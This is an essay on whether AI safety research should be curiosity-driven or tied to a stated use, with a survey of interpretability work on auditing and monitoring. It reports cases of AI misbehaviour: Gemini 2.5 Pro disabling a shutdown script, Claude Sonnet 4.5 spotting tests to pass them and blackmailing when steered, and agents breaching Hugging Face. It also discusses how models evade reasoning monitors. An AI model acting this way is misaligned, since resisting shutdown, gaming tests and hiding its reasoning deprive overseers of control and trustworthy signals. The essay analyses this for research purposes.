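The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists make the fastest progress when they choose their own problems. He imagined a group of people who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If each helper gets a separate heap of pieces, few pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can be no more effective than that person. The helpers do best when they work in sight of each other, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible.

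The puzzle comparison assumes that everybody wants the whole picture and doesn't mind which part appears first. If the helpers needed one corner by Friday, they would do better to agree on which corner and search for its pieces, even if this delayed the rest of the puzzle. The method also requires everyone to see the pieces already in place, but AI companies keep some of their findings secret. Polanyi also wanted scientists to judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, and wanted grants to follow that opinion. But he called the aim of guiding science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

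The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies fund too little basic research because they can't capture all of its benefits. Suppose a project costs 10, would earn the company 6, and would bring other people benefits worth 20. The company would lose 4, so it declines, although society would have gained 16. The problem is worst for basic research because its uses may turn up in industries where the company does no business. It can affect applied research too, since rivals may copy an improvement without paying for it, as the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) points out.

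Nelson's argument explains why companies left to themselves would do too little basic research, and why governments should pay for more. It is much less help to a safety funder deciding *which* research to support. The 20 in the example is an estimate of benefits to other people, and a funder with no idea where those benefits would come from has no reason to estimate 20 rather than 2.

### Could nobody have stated a use?

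Maxwell is a weaker example for Flexner than he first appears, because telegraph engineering influenced his theory. In the early 1850s, engineers found unexplained signal delays on underground wires and undersea telegraph cables. Hunt argues in *The Bottom Line* that such puzzles helped drive the development of electromagnetic theory. Hunt (2020) writes in *The Ohm, the Speed of Light, and Maxwell's Theory* that cable problems pervaded the field when Maxwell took it up in 1854. From 1862 to 1864, Maxwell served on a committee on electrical standards, formed largely to meet the needs of the submarine telegraph industry. This work persuaded him to base his theory on measurable quantities instead of an imagined mechanism.

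None of this would have let Maxwell foresee radio. But if a funder had asked him in 1862 what his research was for, he could have talked about cables. That would have been a respectable theory of impact and would have got him the money, even though it missed the main benefit. The first step of Ngo's argument can therefore be true while the second fails, because even if nobody can state the best use of a great discovery, the discoverer may be able to state a good enough one.

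David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, used the similar case of Galileo to defend curiosity at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how Galileo showed the Venetian Senate that a telescope could reveal ships hours before the naked eye could, and the senators doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky instead. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, because Galileo had long grappled with the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added a passage about Copernicus. Within a few years of discovering Jupiter's moons, Galileo was also trying to interest the Spanish crown in using them to find longitude at sea.

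Other discoveries probably would have failed the test. Flexner tells of Paul Ehrlich, a seventeen-year-old student who neglected dissection and covered his desk in coloured spots. When his professor asked what he was doing, he said "Ich probiere", roughly "I'm just trying things". He could not have said what use the work would have, but the professor left him alone, and the stains Ehrlich developed became the standard way to examine blood.

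Thomas Edison made the opposite choice when he heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an odd effect, wrote it down and went back to making electric lights. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, repeats a historian's remark that if Edison had considered what the effect meant, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns of the same danger in interpretability today. It argues that if people judge a method only by whether it beats simpler ones at a task, the research that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding".

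All these stories are about research that succeeded or nearly did. Suppose 1,000 curiosity-driven projects produce ten great discoveries, and 200 projects with a stated use produce four. A history of great discoveries would contain ten stories in favour of curiosity and four against, even though the projects with a stated use succeeded twice as often, at 2% against 1%. Essays like Flexner's leave out the curiosity-driven projects that failed. The record also cannot include some cases that would support Ngo, in which a discovery was never made because a funder asked what the research was for.

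Unforeseen results also occur outside basic research. One of Flexner's own examples is a French rayon factory where the water supply to the spinning machines failed. The workmen noticed that the fibre spun better without water, and dry spinning became a major industrial process. Unforeseen results are evidence that people should pay attention to what they find, whatever the original aim of their work.

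### Segerie's reply and Ngo's answer

Segerie replied in 2023 that Ngo's argument "proves too much". If nobody can foresee the uses of research, the same defence would apply equally to every research direction, including those Ngo considers a waste of time. Segerie therefore insisted on examining the particular difficulties of each direction.

Ngo answered that people seeking fundamental breakthroughs should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give rapid feedback. Ngo thought interpretability fit this description, and that a standard that rejected such reasons for doing research would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past.

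These criteria do distinguish between research directions, as another exchange in the same thread shows. A commenter suggested that anyone who wanted a principled understanding of deep learning should work directly on mathematical theories of it, such as the neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks learn. Ngo doubted that this was more direct, because the theory would still have to explain why networks succeed on real-world data. He added that earlier theory had been "anti-helpful" for predicting that they would. Ngo preferred a paper that tied networks' success to features of the physical world, such as symmetry. Both people compared basic research in detail without needing to name an application.

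But Ngo's criteria identify good science in general, and the field wants science that also makes AI safer. Research on making models more powerful also involves deep problems and fascinating phenomena, and it gets even faster feedback. To prefer interpretability, Ngo needs a further premise, and in 2023 he argued that understanding what goes on inside neural networks is how people get safety by design. That premise is a very short theory of impact. Segerie's objection therefore shows that Ngo's criteria are not a complete defence of interpretability, but it does not refute his whole position.

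Ngo also complained that Segerie often argued in the form "I don't see how X". Of course you won't see how to do something, Ngo wrote, until somebody invents a technique for it. How much the failure to see a use should count against a research direction depends on how often useful research has a visible use beforehand. Suppose a research direction has an even chance of proving useful, and nobody can see a use for it yet.

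- If people can see a use in advance for 10% of useful directions and 5% of useless ones, then not seeing one lowers the chance from 50% to about 49%.
- If they can see one for 80% of useful directions and 30% of useless ones, it lowers the chance to about 22%.

Ngo's examples suggest that we live in a world like the one with the small drop, while Segerie reasons as if we live in the other. Anecdotes about geniuses can't show who is closer to the truth.

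### Attempts to count

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to find out what its research spending had achieved (Sherwin and Isenson, *Science*, 1967). Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems and traced the advances that had made them better than their predecessors. They found about 700 advances, of which 9% were scientific and the rest technological. Research with no practical aim accounted for 0.3% of the total.

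The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The study traced the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder. It identified 341 key events and attributed about 70% of them to research with no practical mission.

Each result suited its sponsor, but the studies conflict less than their percentages suggest. Project Hindsight looked back only about 20 years, whereas TRACES looked back 50 years or more and found that research without a mission had peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Weapons engineers in the 1960s used Maxwell's equations every day, but Project Hindsight did not count them because Maxwell had published them a century earlier. The percentages also depend on how finely the investigators divided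 history into events. Ten small improvements to a circuit may count ten times as much as one theory that took a decade.

Comroe and Dripps tried to be more systematic in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to choose the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, took the top ten, and picked out 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. In 41% of the articles, the researchers had expressed no interest in a clinical problem. People lobbying for basic research often cited this figure. But the choice of essential articles depended on judgment, and Grant, Green and Mason concluded in a 2003 reassessment that others could not reliably repeat the study. Using their own method, which followed citations, they estimated that between 2% and 21% of the research behind advances in newborn care was basic.

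All these studies start from successes and work back, so they can't show how often research fails. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis worked forward in *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003). They collected 101 articles published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983 that explicitly promised a new treatment or other medical use. About 20 years later, 27 of the promised technologies had been tested in a published randomised trial, five were licensed, and one was widely used.

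Both sides can cite this study. Stated uses were very poor forecasts, as Ngo would expect, and a funder who trusted them would have been disappointed in about a hundred cases. But the study has no comparison group of articles that promised no uses, so it can't show that those did better.

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat linked more than 365,000 grants, awarded over 27 years by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. Basic and applied grants were about equally likely to produce such an article. A citation in a patent is weak evidence that the invention depended on the article, and many patents are worthless. Still, if a stated practical aim were a good guide to later use, a sample this large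 should have shown a difference between basic and applied grants.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat used quirks in how the NIH allocates money to estimate the effects of extra funding. They found that an additional $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents from companies, roughly half of them for a disease other than the one the money was meant for.

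This is what happened with Maxwell's work, on a larger scale. The researchers had a use in mind, but their work often turned out to be useful for something else. This did little harm because the NIH wants to cure every disease, so a cancer grant that leads to a diabetes drug is a success. But if an AI safety funder supports a study of deception in models and it ends up making chatbots faster, the funder has gained nothing and may have done harm. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing improvements that came out of it, and several of these made models more capable rather than safer, including a record-breaking image classifier and better designs for language models. Research can be as useful as Ngo hopes even if its uses have little to do with safety.

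### Freedom to fail

The studies of patents and medical advances provide little evidence about Ngo's worry that thinking about payoffs spoils researchers' judgment. The best evidence comes from a comparison of two ways of funding biologists. During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supported people for five years at a time, encouraged them to take risks and change direction, and treated early failure leniently. NIH grants were usually shorter and paid for a specific project the applicant had described in advance.

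Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH money. After adjusting for earlier achievements, they estimated that HHMI funding raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most-cited 1%. The HHMI investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more hits and more failures if freedom leads people to take bigger risks.

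However, HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and may have spotted talent that the statistical adjustment missed. It also gave them more money, and its prestige may have attracted citations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having to state a use, because the two kinds of funding also differ in length and tolerance of failure. And HHMI picked people with outstanding records, and a young field has few of them. The study supports giving proven researchers a lot of freedom, but it is weak evidence about how much to give a student who has just finished a training course.

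### Does AI safety need a breakthrough?

Even if free inquiry produces more breakthroughs, AI safety may not need them. In the 2025 thread, Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from modest improvements to the existing situation, which Ngo had called marginalist approaches. Shah thought that work such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure in advance that it would.

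Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it had combined two complaints, one about safety work aimed mostly at political outcomes and another about making models safer by engineering, without trying to understand anything fundamental about intelligence. Shah repeated the claim about progress with "engineering" in place of "marginalist", but acknowledged that "engineering" now included much of what most people would call science. That makes the claim easier to accept and less damaging to Ngo's argument. Most progress could come in small steps even if this particular problem required a large one.

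Ngo thought that it does because engineering leaves people relying on luck. He called interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of how agents reason and choose) roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good, and was unsure whether much of the rest helps or harms. Shah accepted that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he thought that engineering approaches reduced the risk substantially on average, and that people should judge them by that average.

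Shah also found it odd that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% while expecting so little from engineering. He thinks that in complex situations the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The effect of a small push is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current chance of success. This is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely but only about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1%, so the same push does about 25 times as much good in the first case. Someone who thinks success is very unlikely therefore has reason to gamble on a breakthrough, while someone who thinks the odds are roughly even should expect many ordinary improvements to help.

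The logistic curve is an assumption, and it is useful only to people who can tell whether their work helps or harms. Ngo's doubts are mostly about whether they can. But if this is so hard to judge for engineering work, it is not obvious why it should be easier for basic research.

Another commenter asked whether open-ended curiosity wasn't "also what got humanity into its current mess", since it had driven AI research until companies and money took over. Ngo replied that the early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that researchers who turned to deep learning put this aim on hold to pursue scores that were easier to measure. On this account, too little curiosity caused the trouble. Ngo conceded that such explanations are easy to make up after the event, and suggested checking whether researchers had been slow to take up deep learning because it gave no insight into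 thinking.

The account is at best half right. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks did much to start the boom, spent decades on them because he wanted to know how the brain works. Flexner had faced the same objection about explosives and poison gas, and answered that scientists were no more to blame for these than for an earthquake. In the same essay, written in 1939, he praised the physicists who had "loosed the boundless energy imprisoned in the atom". A safety funder, however, is concerned with what will happen rather than who is to blame. Using virology as an example, a contributor to another forum discussion sensibly proposed funding curious people generously when their experiments are harmless and requiring a theory of change when the experiments are dangerous.

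### Years instead of decades

The research that Flexner admired had a long time to become useful. Hertz's experiments came more than 20 years after Maxwell's equations, and commercial radio came later still. The longer research takes to become useful, the more a short deadline counts against it.

Suppose an open-ended project has a 1% chance of leading to a discovery worth 300 units, so its expected value is 3 units if time is unlimited. A project with a clear use reliably produces 1 unit of value almost at once. Suppose also that the wait before anyone can use the discovery averages *m* years and follows an exponential distribution, the simplest model of an unpredictable delay. The chance that the discovery is usable before a deadline of *T* years is then 1 − e^(−T/m), so the open-ended project's expected value is 3(1 − e^(−T/m)) units.

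| Deadline | Value if the average wait is 25 years | Value if the average wait is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.34 | 1.35 |
| 10 years | 0.99 | 2.59 |
| 30 years | 2.10 | 2.99 |

With an average wait of 25 years, the open-ended project beats the directed one only if the deadline is more than about ten years away. With an average wait of five years, it wins even if the deadline is three years away. The exponential model is biased in favor of basic research because it makes very short waits fairly common, whereas most of the research in TRACES was decades old before anyone used it.

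The average wait in AI may be much shorter than in medicine. A researcher can test an idea about a language model in an afternoon, without a clinical trial, and engineers can adopt a published technique within months. If AI systems do more of the research themselves, the wait should shrink further. A deadline strengthens the case for Ngo's preference for problems with rapid feedback, and makes research that would need a generation of successors much harder to defend.

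War is the usual example of science under a deadline, and Bush's report has evidence for both sides. The death rate from disease in the US Army fell from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second. Bush wrote that the advances behind this drop would have been impossible without a large backlog of basic research from before the war. But most research during the war applied what scientists already knew. Penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated its development, without dictating how each laboratory should work.

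People with a deadline tend to rely on existing knowledge, and how well this works depends on how much of it there is. AI safety has little of its own, though it can borrow from mathematics, neuroscience and computer security. A field that expects several more years could reasonably keep adding to its knowledge while moving more of its people to applications as the deadline approaches. Nobody knows when the deadline will come, which is a reason to always do some of both. Nanda's team emphasizes practical tasks but agrees that some part of the field should do research driven purely by curiosity.

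### Use-inspired basic research

The argument so far has treated curiosity and usefulness as rivals, which the political scientist Donald Stokes thought was a mistake inherited from Bush. People had come to picture research as a line from basic to applied work, so that a scientist who moved towards one end had to move away from the other. Stokes's counterexample was Louis Pasteur, who wanted both to understand disease at the most fundamental level and to save silkworms, sheep and wine. Pasteur belonged at both ends of the line, and placing him in the middle would have missed how strongly he cared about each goal.

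Stokes therefore replaced the line with two separate questions.

| | No practical use in mind | Practical use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research, such as Niels Bohr's model of the atom | Use-inspired basic research, such as Pasteur's on microbes |
| Does not seek it | Not empty, but Stokes gives it no name | Pure applied research, such as Edison's on electric light |

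Even Flexner conceded that Pasteur "was different", a great scientist who took on practical problems and drew far-reaching theory from them. Irving Langmuir was another. He became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was making. Working out their physics won him a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for patents that secured the company's market position for years.

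*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* proposes that AI safety researchers follow Pasteur's example by doing basic research aimed at making safety cases possible. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given environment. Engineers who design a nuclear reactor in the United States must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 per year. They can do this because physicists understand what happens inside a reactor. According to the paper, nobody can yet make such an argument for very capable AI systems, and trying is like estimating a reactor's risk without nuclear physics.

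Basic researchers could then look to the missing parts of the argument for questions to study. Suppose a company wants to claim that its model will behave in use as it did in tests. Nobody can support that claim without knowing under what conditions training produces models that behave differently when unobserved, and a scientist could study this for years out of fascination alone. Engineers would tell the scientist which assumptions they most need to check, and regulators would say what standard of evidence they require. The proposal compares this with the physicists and radio engineers who worked together during the Second World War. They had different aims and methods but could trade ideas because they were building the same equipment.

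The proposal does not work out any particular safety case and, by its own account, research that starts from one may still become "blue sky". It also covers only part of a theory of impact. A safety case has obvious users, but the company might ignore it and a rival might do without one, as in the auditing example.

Use-inspired research removes much of the disagreement between Ngo and Segerie. Researchers who do it must identify a gap in knowledge that prevents people from doing something they need to do. They don't have to predict the answer or what else it might make possible, which Newton and Darwin could not have known. Ngo's favourite research mostly meets this requirement, since Ngo wants to understand networks because that would make them safer. It also gives Segerie what he asked for, because showing that a well-chosen gap stands in the way of a practical need is a reason to think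 the research would help.

They could still disagree about Ehrlich's coloured spots. Some valuable research is like Bohr's, done without a use in mind, and a rule that all safety research must be use-inspired would exclude it. The evidence from patents and HHMI suggests that this would be a mistake, at least where the researchers are very good and there is time to wait for results. The evidence doesn't show whether such research should get 5% of the field's effort or 40%.

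Pasteur could also test his ideas on the practical problem that inspired them. In 1881 he vaccinated a group of sheep against anthrax, infected them along with an unvaccinated group, and within days could see from the survivors whether the vaccine had worked. Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe from future AI systems are inspired by a practical problem too, but they must test their ideas on today's models and hope that the results carry over.

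## Interpretability research as a test of both views

Interpretability researchers have tested their ideas on real models for several years, so anyone can now compare their record with what Nanda and Segerie expected. In a 2023 post, Segerie made claims specific enough to check. Nanda and Segerie have since publicly revised their views, each moving some way towards the other's.

### Segerie's claims three years on

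In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie observed that people who audited models "do not use interpretability". Instead, they got the model to talk and judged its answers. He added that nobody had publicly reported using an interpretability technique in a leading commercial model such as ChatGPT. Both observations described 2023, so later events can't refute them, but his conclusion that auditing a model for deception with interpretability was "out of reach" has held up less well.

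*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One copy of a language model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two copies are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. The auditors found cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but never said so. Someone who read only Claude's answers would have missed these cases. The auditors also supported their findings with other methods.

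The observation about commercial use is out of date too, at least if interpretability includes any use of a model's activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, small classifiers that detect a particular pattern in a model's activations, as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for work that explains a model's behaviour. Segerie's scepticism seems more plausible on that definition, because a probe can flag behaviour without explaining it.

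Interpretability may still be of little use to investigators outside the AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR wrote a 91-page report on what the agents had done. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. But METR could not even query the main model involved, so better interpretability tools would not have helped it much.

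Segerie reviewed his own post around the start of 2025 and roughly estimated the probability that each claim had been right. He no longer thought that auditing for deception was out of reach, but he thought it was much simpler without interpretability. He withdrew the claim that useful interpretability findings would be too dangerous to publish. He also regretted dismissing the "genuine value" of understanding how models work. He was now unsure about the post's central claim, that whatever you want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task.

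That is a demanding standard, because an auditor can use interpretability alongside other methods. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is pessimistic about reliable safeguards of any kind, but values interpretability as a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and a tool that reads activations misses 40%. The tool is worse, but if the two make their mistakes independently, only 8% of deceptive models get past both. If the tool misses every model that the test misses, it adds nothing. So its value depends on which models it catches as well as how many.

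Segerie's argument compared interpretability with monitoring models' written reasoning, and the most important change since his review is that monitoring, the method he preferred, is getting weaker. He expected models to keep reasoning in plain English, so that people could read that reasoning instead of examining activations. In early 2025 he still thought this was probably right. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

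| Claim in 2023 | Segerie's verdict, around early 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability can't audit models for deception | Unsure (30–70%); "out of reach" was too strong | Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Useful findings will be too dangerous to publish | Basically wrong (under 10%) | Anthropic released the code for its activation-reading tool |
| Models will reason in readable English | Probably right (70–90%) | Anthropic and OpenAI report that their newer models are harder to monitor this way |

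Segerie remained more than 90% confident that the interpretability teams at DeepMind and OpenAI did less to reduce risk than those companies' safety policies and tests of dangerous abilities. He may be right, but by then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the kind of work he was recommending. Nobody has measured how much either kind of work reduced risk.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

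Segerie's opinion of interpretability rose mainly because sparse autoencoders worked much better than he had expected, but they disappointed the DeepMind team that had spent a year on them.

An activation at one point in a language model is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers would like to read it as a handful of concepts, but the numbers don't match concepts one to one. A model seems to store more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern spread across many of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions:

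1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation *x* at one place in the network.
2. An encoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, nearly all of them zero and none of them negative.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d* and adds up the results, giving the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where *b* is a fixed offset.
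4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ as small as possible. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.
5. People, or other models, look at the passages where a feature is strongest and try to name it.

An example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the decoder has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3A + 4B and 5C. Both are exact, but 5C has a lower penalty because it uses one feature instead of two and has a total strength of 5 instead of 7. If C stands for "legal language", for example, a person can interpret the activation.

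Real activations rarely fit a simple description exactly, so using one usually loses some accuracy. For (3.2, 3.9), 5C has a squared error of 0.05, while 3.2A + 3.9B is exact but has a total strength of 7.1. The description 5C still has the lower training loss as long as λ exceeds 0.05/2.1, or about 0.024.

Researchers therefore score a sparse autoencoder on sparsity, the average number of features active at once, and on reconstruction error. They can measure reconstruction error as the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They can also replace the activation *x* with its reconstruction x̂ in the running model and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. If the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when they delete the activation, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, then the autoencoder has recovered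 (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95% of the loss. A new design counts as an improvement if it recovers more of the loss at the same sparsity.

A score of 95% can still leave out a lot, because a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 can separate a strong language model from a far smaller one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained in a 2023 comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that replacing parts of a model with people's explanations of them typically made it perform worse than "much, much tinier models". Segerie made a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders in his review, writing that a reconstruction that captured only 65% of the variance would give a very poor model.

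### Why the scores taught DeepMind's team so little

Nanda and colleagues took up sparse autoencoders because an interpretable version of any activation would have made many other problems easier. They spent much of 2024 on them, found designs with better scores, and confirmed that the method still ran on very large models. Looking back, they felt they had learned little in the first six months about whether the original hope was realistic. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected it, and nobody could say how small the error needed to be or what a smaller error would allow people to do.

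They learned more when they tried to use the features for practical tasks. One prediction was that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would do better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training data. It mostly did not. They mention one counterexample, on detecting personal information, but even there the sparse autoencoder did worse on English text. Results were also poor on unlearning (making a model forget something).

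Sparse autoencoders turned up things nobody had been looking for. Two students working with the team were studying why models hallucinate and found features that were active only when the model had information about the person or thing in question. By strengthening or weakening these features, they could make a model give a made-up answer instead of "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to simple factual questions. The team concluded that the tool is good for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset of examples. It cut back the work on grounds of opportunity cost, because the work "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

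Others have had better experiences with sparse autoencoders. According to Segerie's review, a company called Sieve used them, apparently with almost no side effects, to control a model that ignored written instructions because its prompts were so long. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), at Anthropic, still called them "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates*. Both examples are consistent with DeepMind's decision, which was about how much effort the technique deserved.

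Good scores were no longer a sign of real progress, because the score could keep rising whether or not the features were useful. The classifier could fail, and when it did, the team had a reason to change its approach.

### A long-term goal, a proxy task and two weeks

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced pragmatic interpretability, an approach meant to produce such failures early. The team contrasts it with ambitious interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer whole networks. Researchers typically start from a theory of change and pick one obstacle on the path as their "North Star". Because the North Star usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet, they then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it.

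If the aim is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers, the North Star might be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Researchers have run a proxy task in which some of them train a model to have a hidden goal and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. This is a fair test of whether people can understand a model. But Nanda's team points out that the investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could partly solve the task. A real scheming AI would be less likely to come with such a dataset.

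Every proxy has some weakness of this kind. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss any model that lies competently. The team therefore asks whether success at the task would persuade you that the North Star was closer, and changes the task if it wouldn't.

Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, even if these involve no interpretability. The team's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence.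 The model then complied every time. Another group found that some coding models occasionally resist even with such an instruction. The Gemini case illustrates Segerie's claim that most things are easier without interpretability.

The team also allows projects that start from curiosity. The researcher picks a setting that is likely to matter, explores it freely for a fixed period, and then looks for a task that could confirm what they found. In one such project, students compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The ordinary model could backtrack decently when given that word, so perhaps it mostly lacked the ability to identify when to backtrack. The students devised a test only after they had this idea. The ordinary model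 wrote the text while the reasoning model determined when to backtrack, and the combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The fixed period at DeepMind is about two weeks. Researchers who have nothing to show by then should drop the project or consciously extend it, and the main advice is to extend only once. In an appendix, the limit is less strict and serves as a time to check in, and longer periods are acceptable for work with slow experiments, such as designing new kinds of model.

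Nanda's team gives several reasons for the change:

- Full reverse-engineering has progressed disappointingly, and most existing techniques struggle with long chains of reasoning and with models that act as agents.
- Models now do things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests, which earlier models barely did.
- The team wants results within about ten years, and especially values work that pays off in two to five, in case powerful AI arrives that soon.
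- Researchers fool themselves easily, and work with regular feedback makes faster progress for the same effort.

The team also claims that the field already has more curiosity-driven research than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. This claim is about the value of adding another researcher, so it doesn't conflict with Ngo's objection that the greatest discoveries come from curiosity. They could both be true if most people in the field were already following their curiosity. But the team's only evidence is its impression of its colleagues. It admits that it's hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do. The course and hackathon figures from 2023 don't help, because they compare interpretability with other subjects rather than comparing the kinds of work within it.

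### The hidden 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda's team chose an audit at Anthropic as its main example. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, so the auditors could infer little from the perfect score about how it would behave elsewhere.

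Lindsey's group at Anthropic used a steering vector to try to make Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to treat its situation as a test. To make a steering vector, researchers write two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, then record the model's activations for each and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". They then subtract that direction from the activations while the model works. With this adjustment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

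Nanda and colleagues worry that the direction might contain more than awareness of tests. If it also carried something related to bad behaviour, the adjustment could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. One way would be to apply the same adjustment in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, and see whether misbehaviour rises there too.

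Lindsey's account makes the worry more pressing. He says many steering vectors stop the model from mentioning that it is in a test without leading it to blackmail anyone. Those vectors may suppress the remark but not the suspicion, or the vectors that do produce blackmail may contribute to it in some way other than by removing the suspicion. Researchers who kept trying vectors until the model misbehaved would eventually find one that worked, so Lindsey thought it would be a mistake to optimise for misbehaviour.

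If the 8% is roughly right, the case is the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can improve a safety audit. It supports pragmatic interpretability because the problem was urgent and well defined, and simple steering did as well as the sparse autoencoders that the field had worked on for years. The researchers also had only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside Sonnet. Nanda's team says the project was not mechanistic interpretability, since it used the model's internals to control behaviour and not to explain it. But people who had learned to work with internals were the right people to do it.

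Supporters of open exploration can cite the same case, because Lindsey's project began with a question rather than a proxy task. Somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model blackmailed more. Lindsey's group generally picks an interesting question and tries things until it finds an answer. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

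Another of the group's projects started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character. They asked only after that whether holding the model to the character would make it harder to manipulate. Lindsey says the project might have gone nowhere if they had set tasks at the start. A limit of two weeks plus one two-week extension might well have ended it too.

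Nanda's team accepts that its limits suit Lindsey's group less well. The group had five people with excellent judgment, and they were among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model, where there was plenty left to find. Most researchers have neither advantage. The group was also curious about whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is in real use, which any safety auditor would want to know. This was much closer to Pasteur's research than to Ehrlich's work on coloured spots.

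### The case for full understanding

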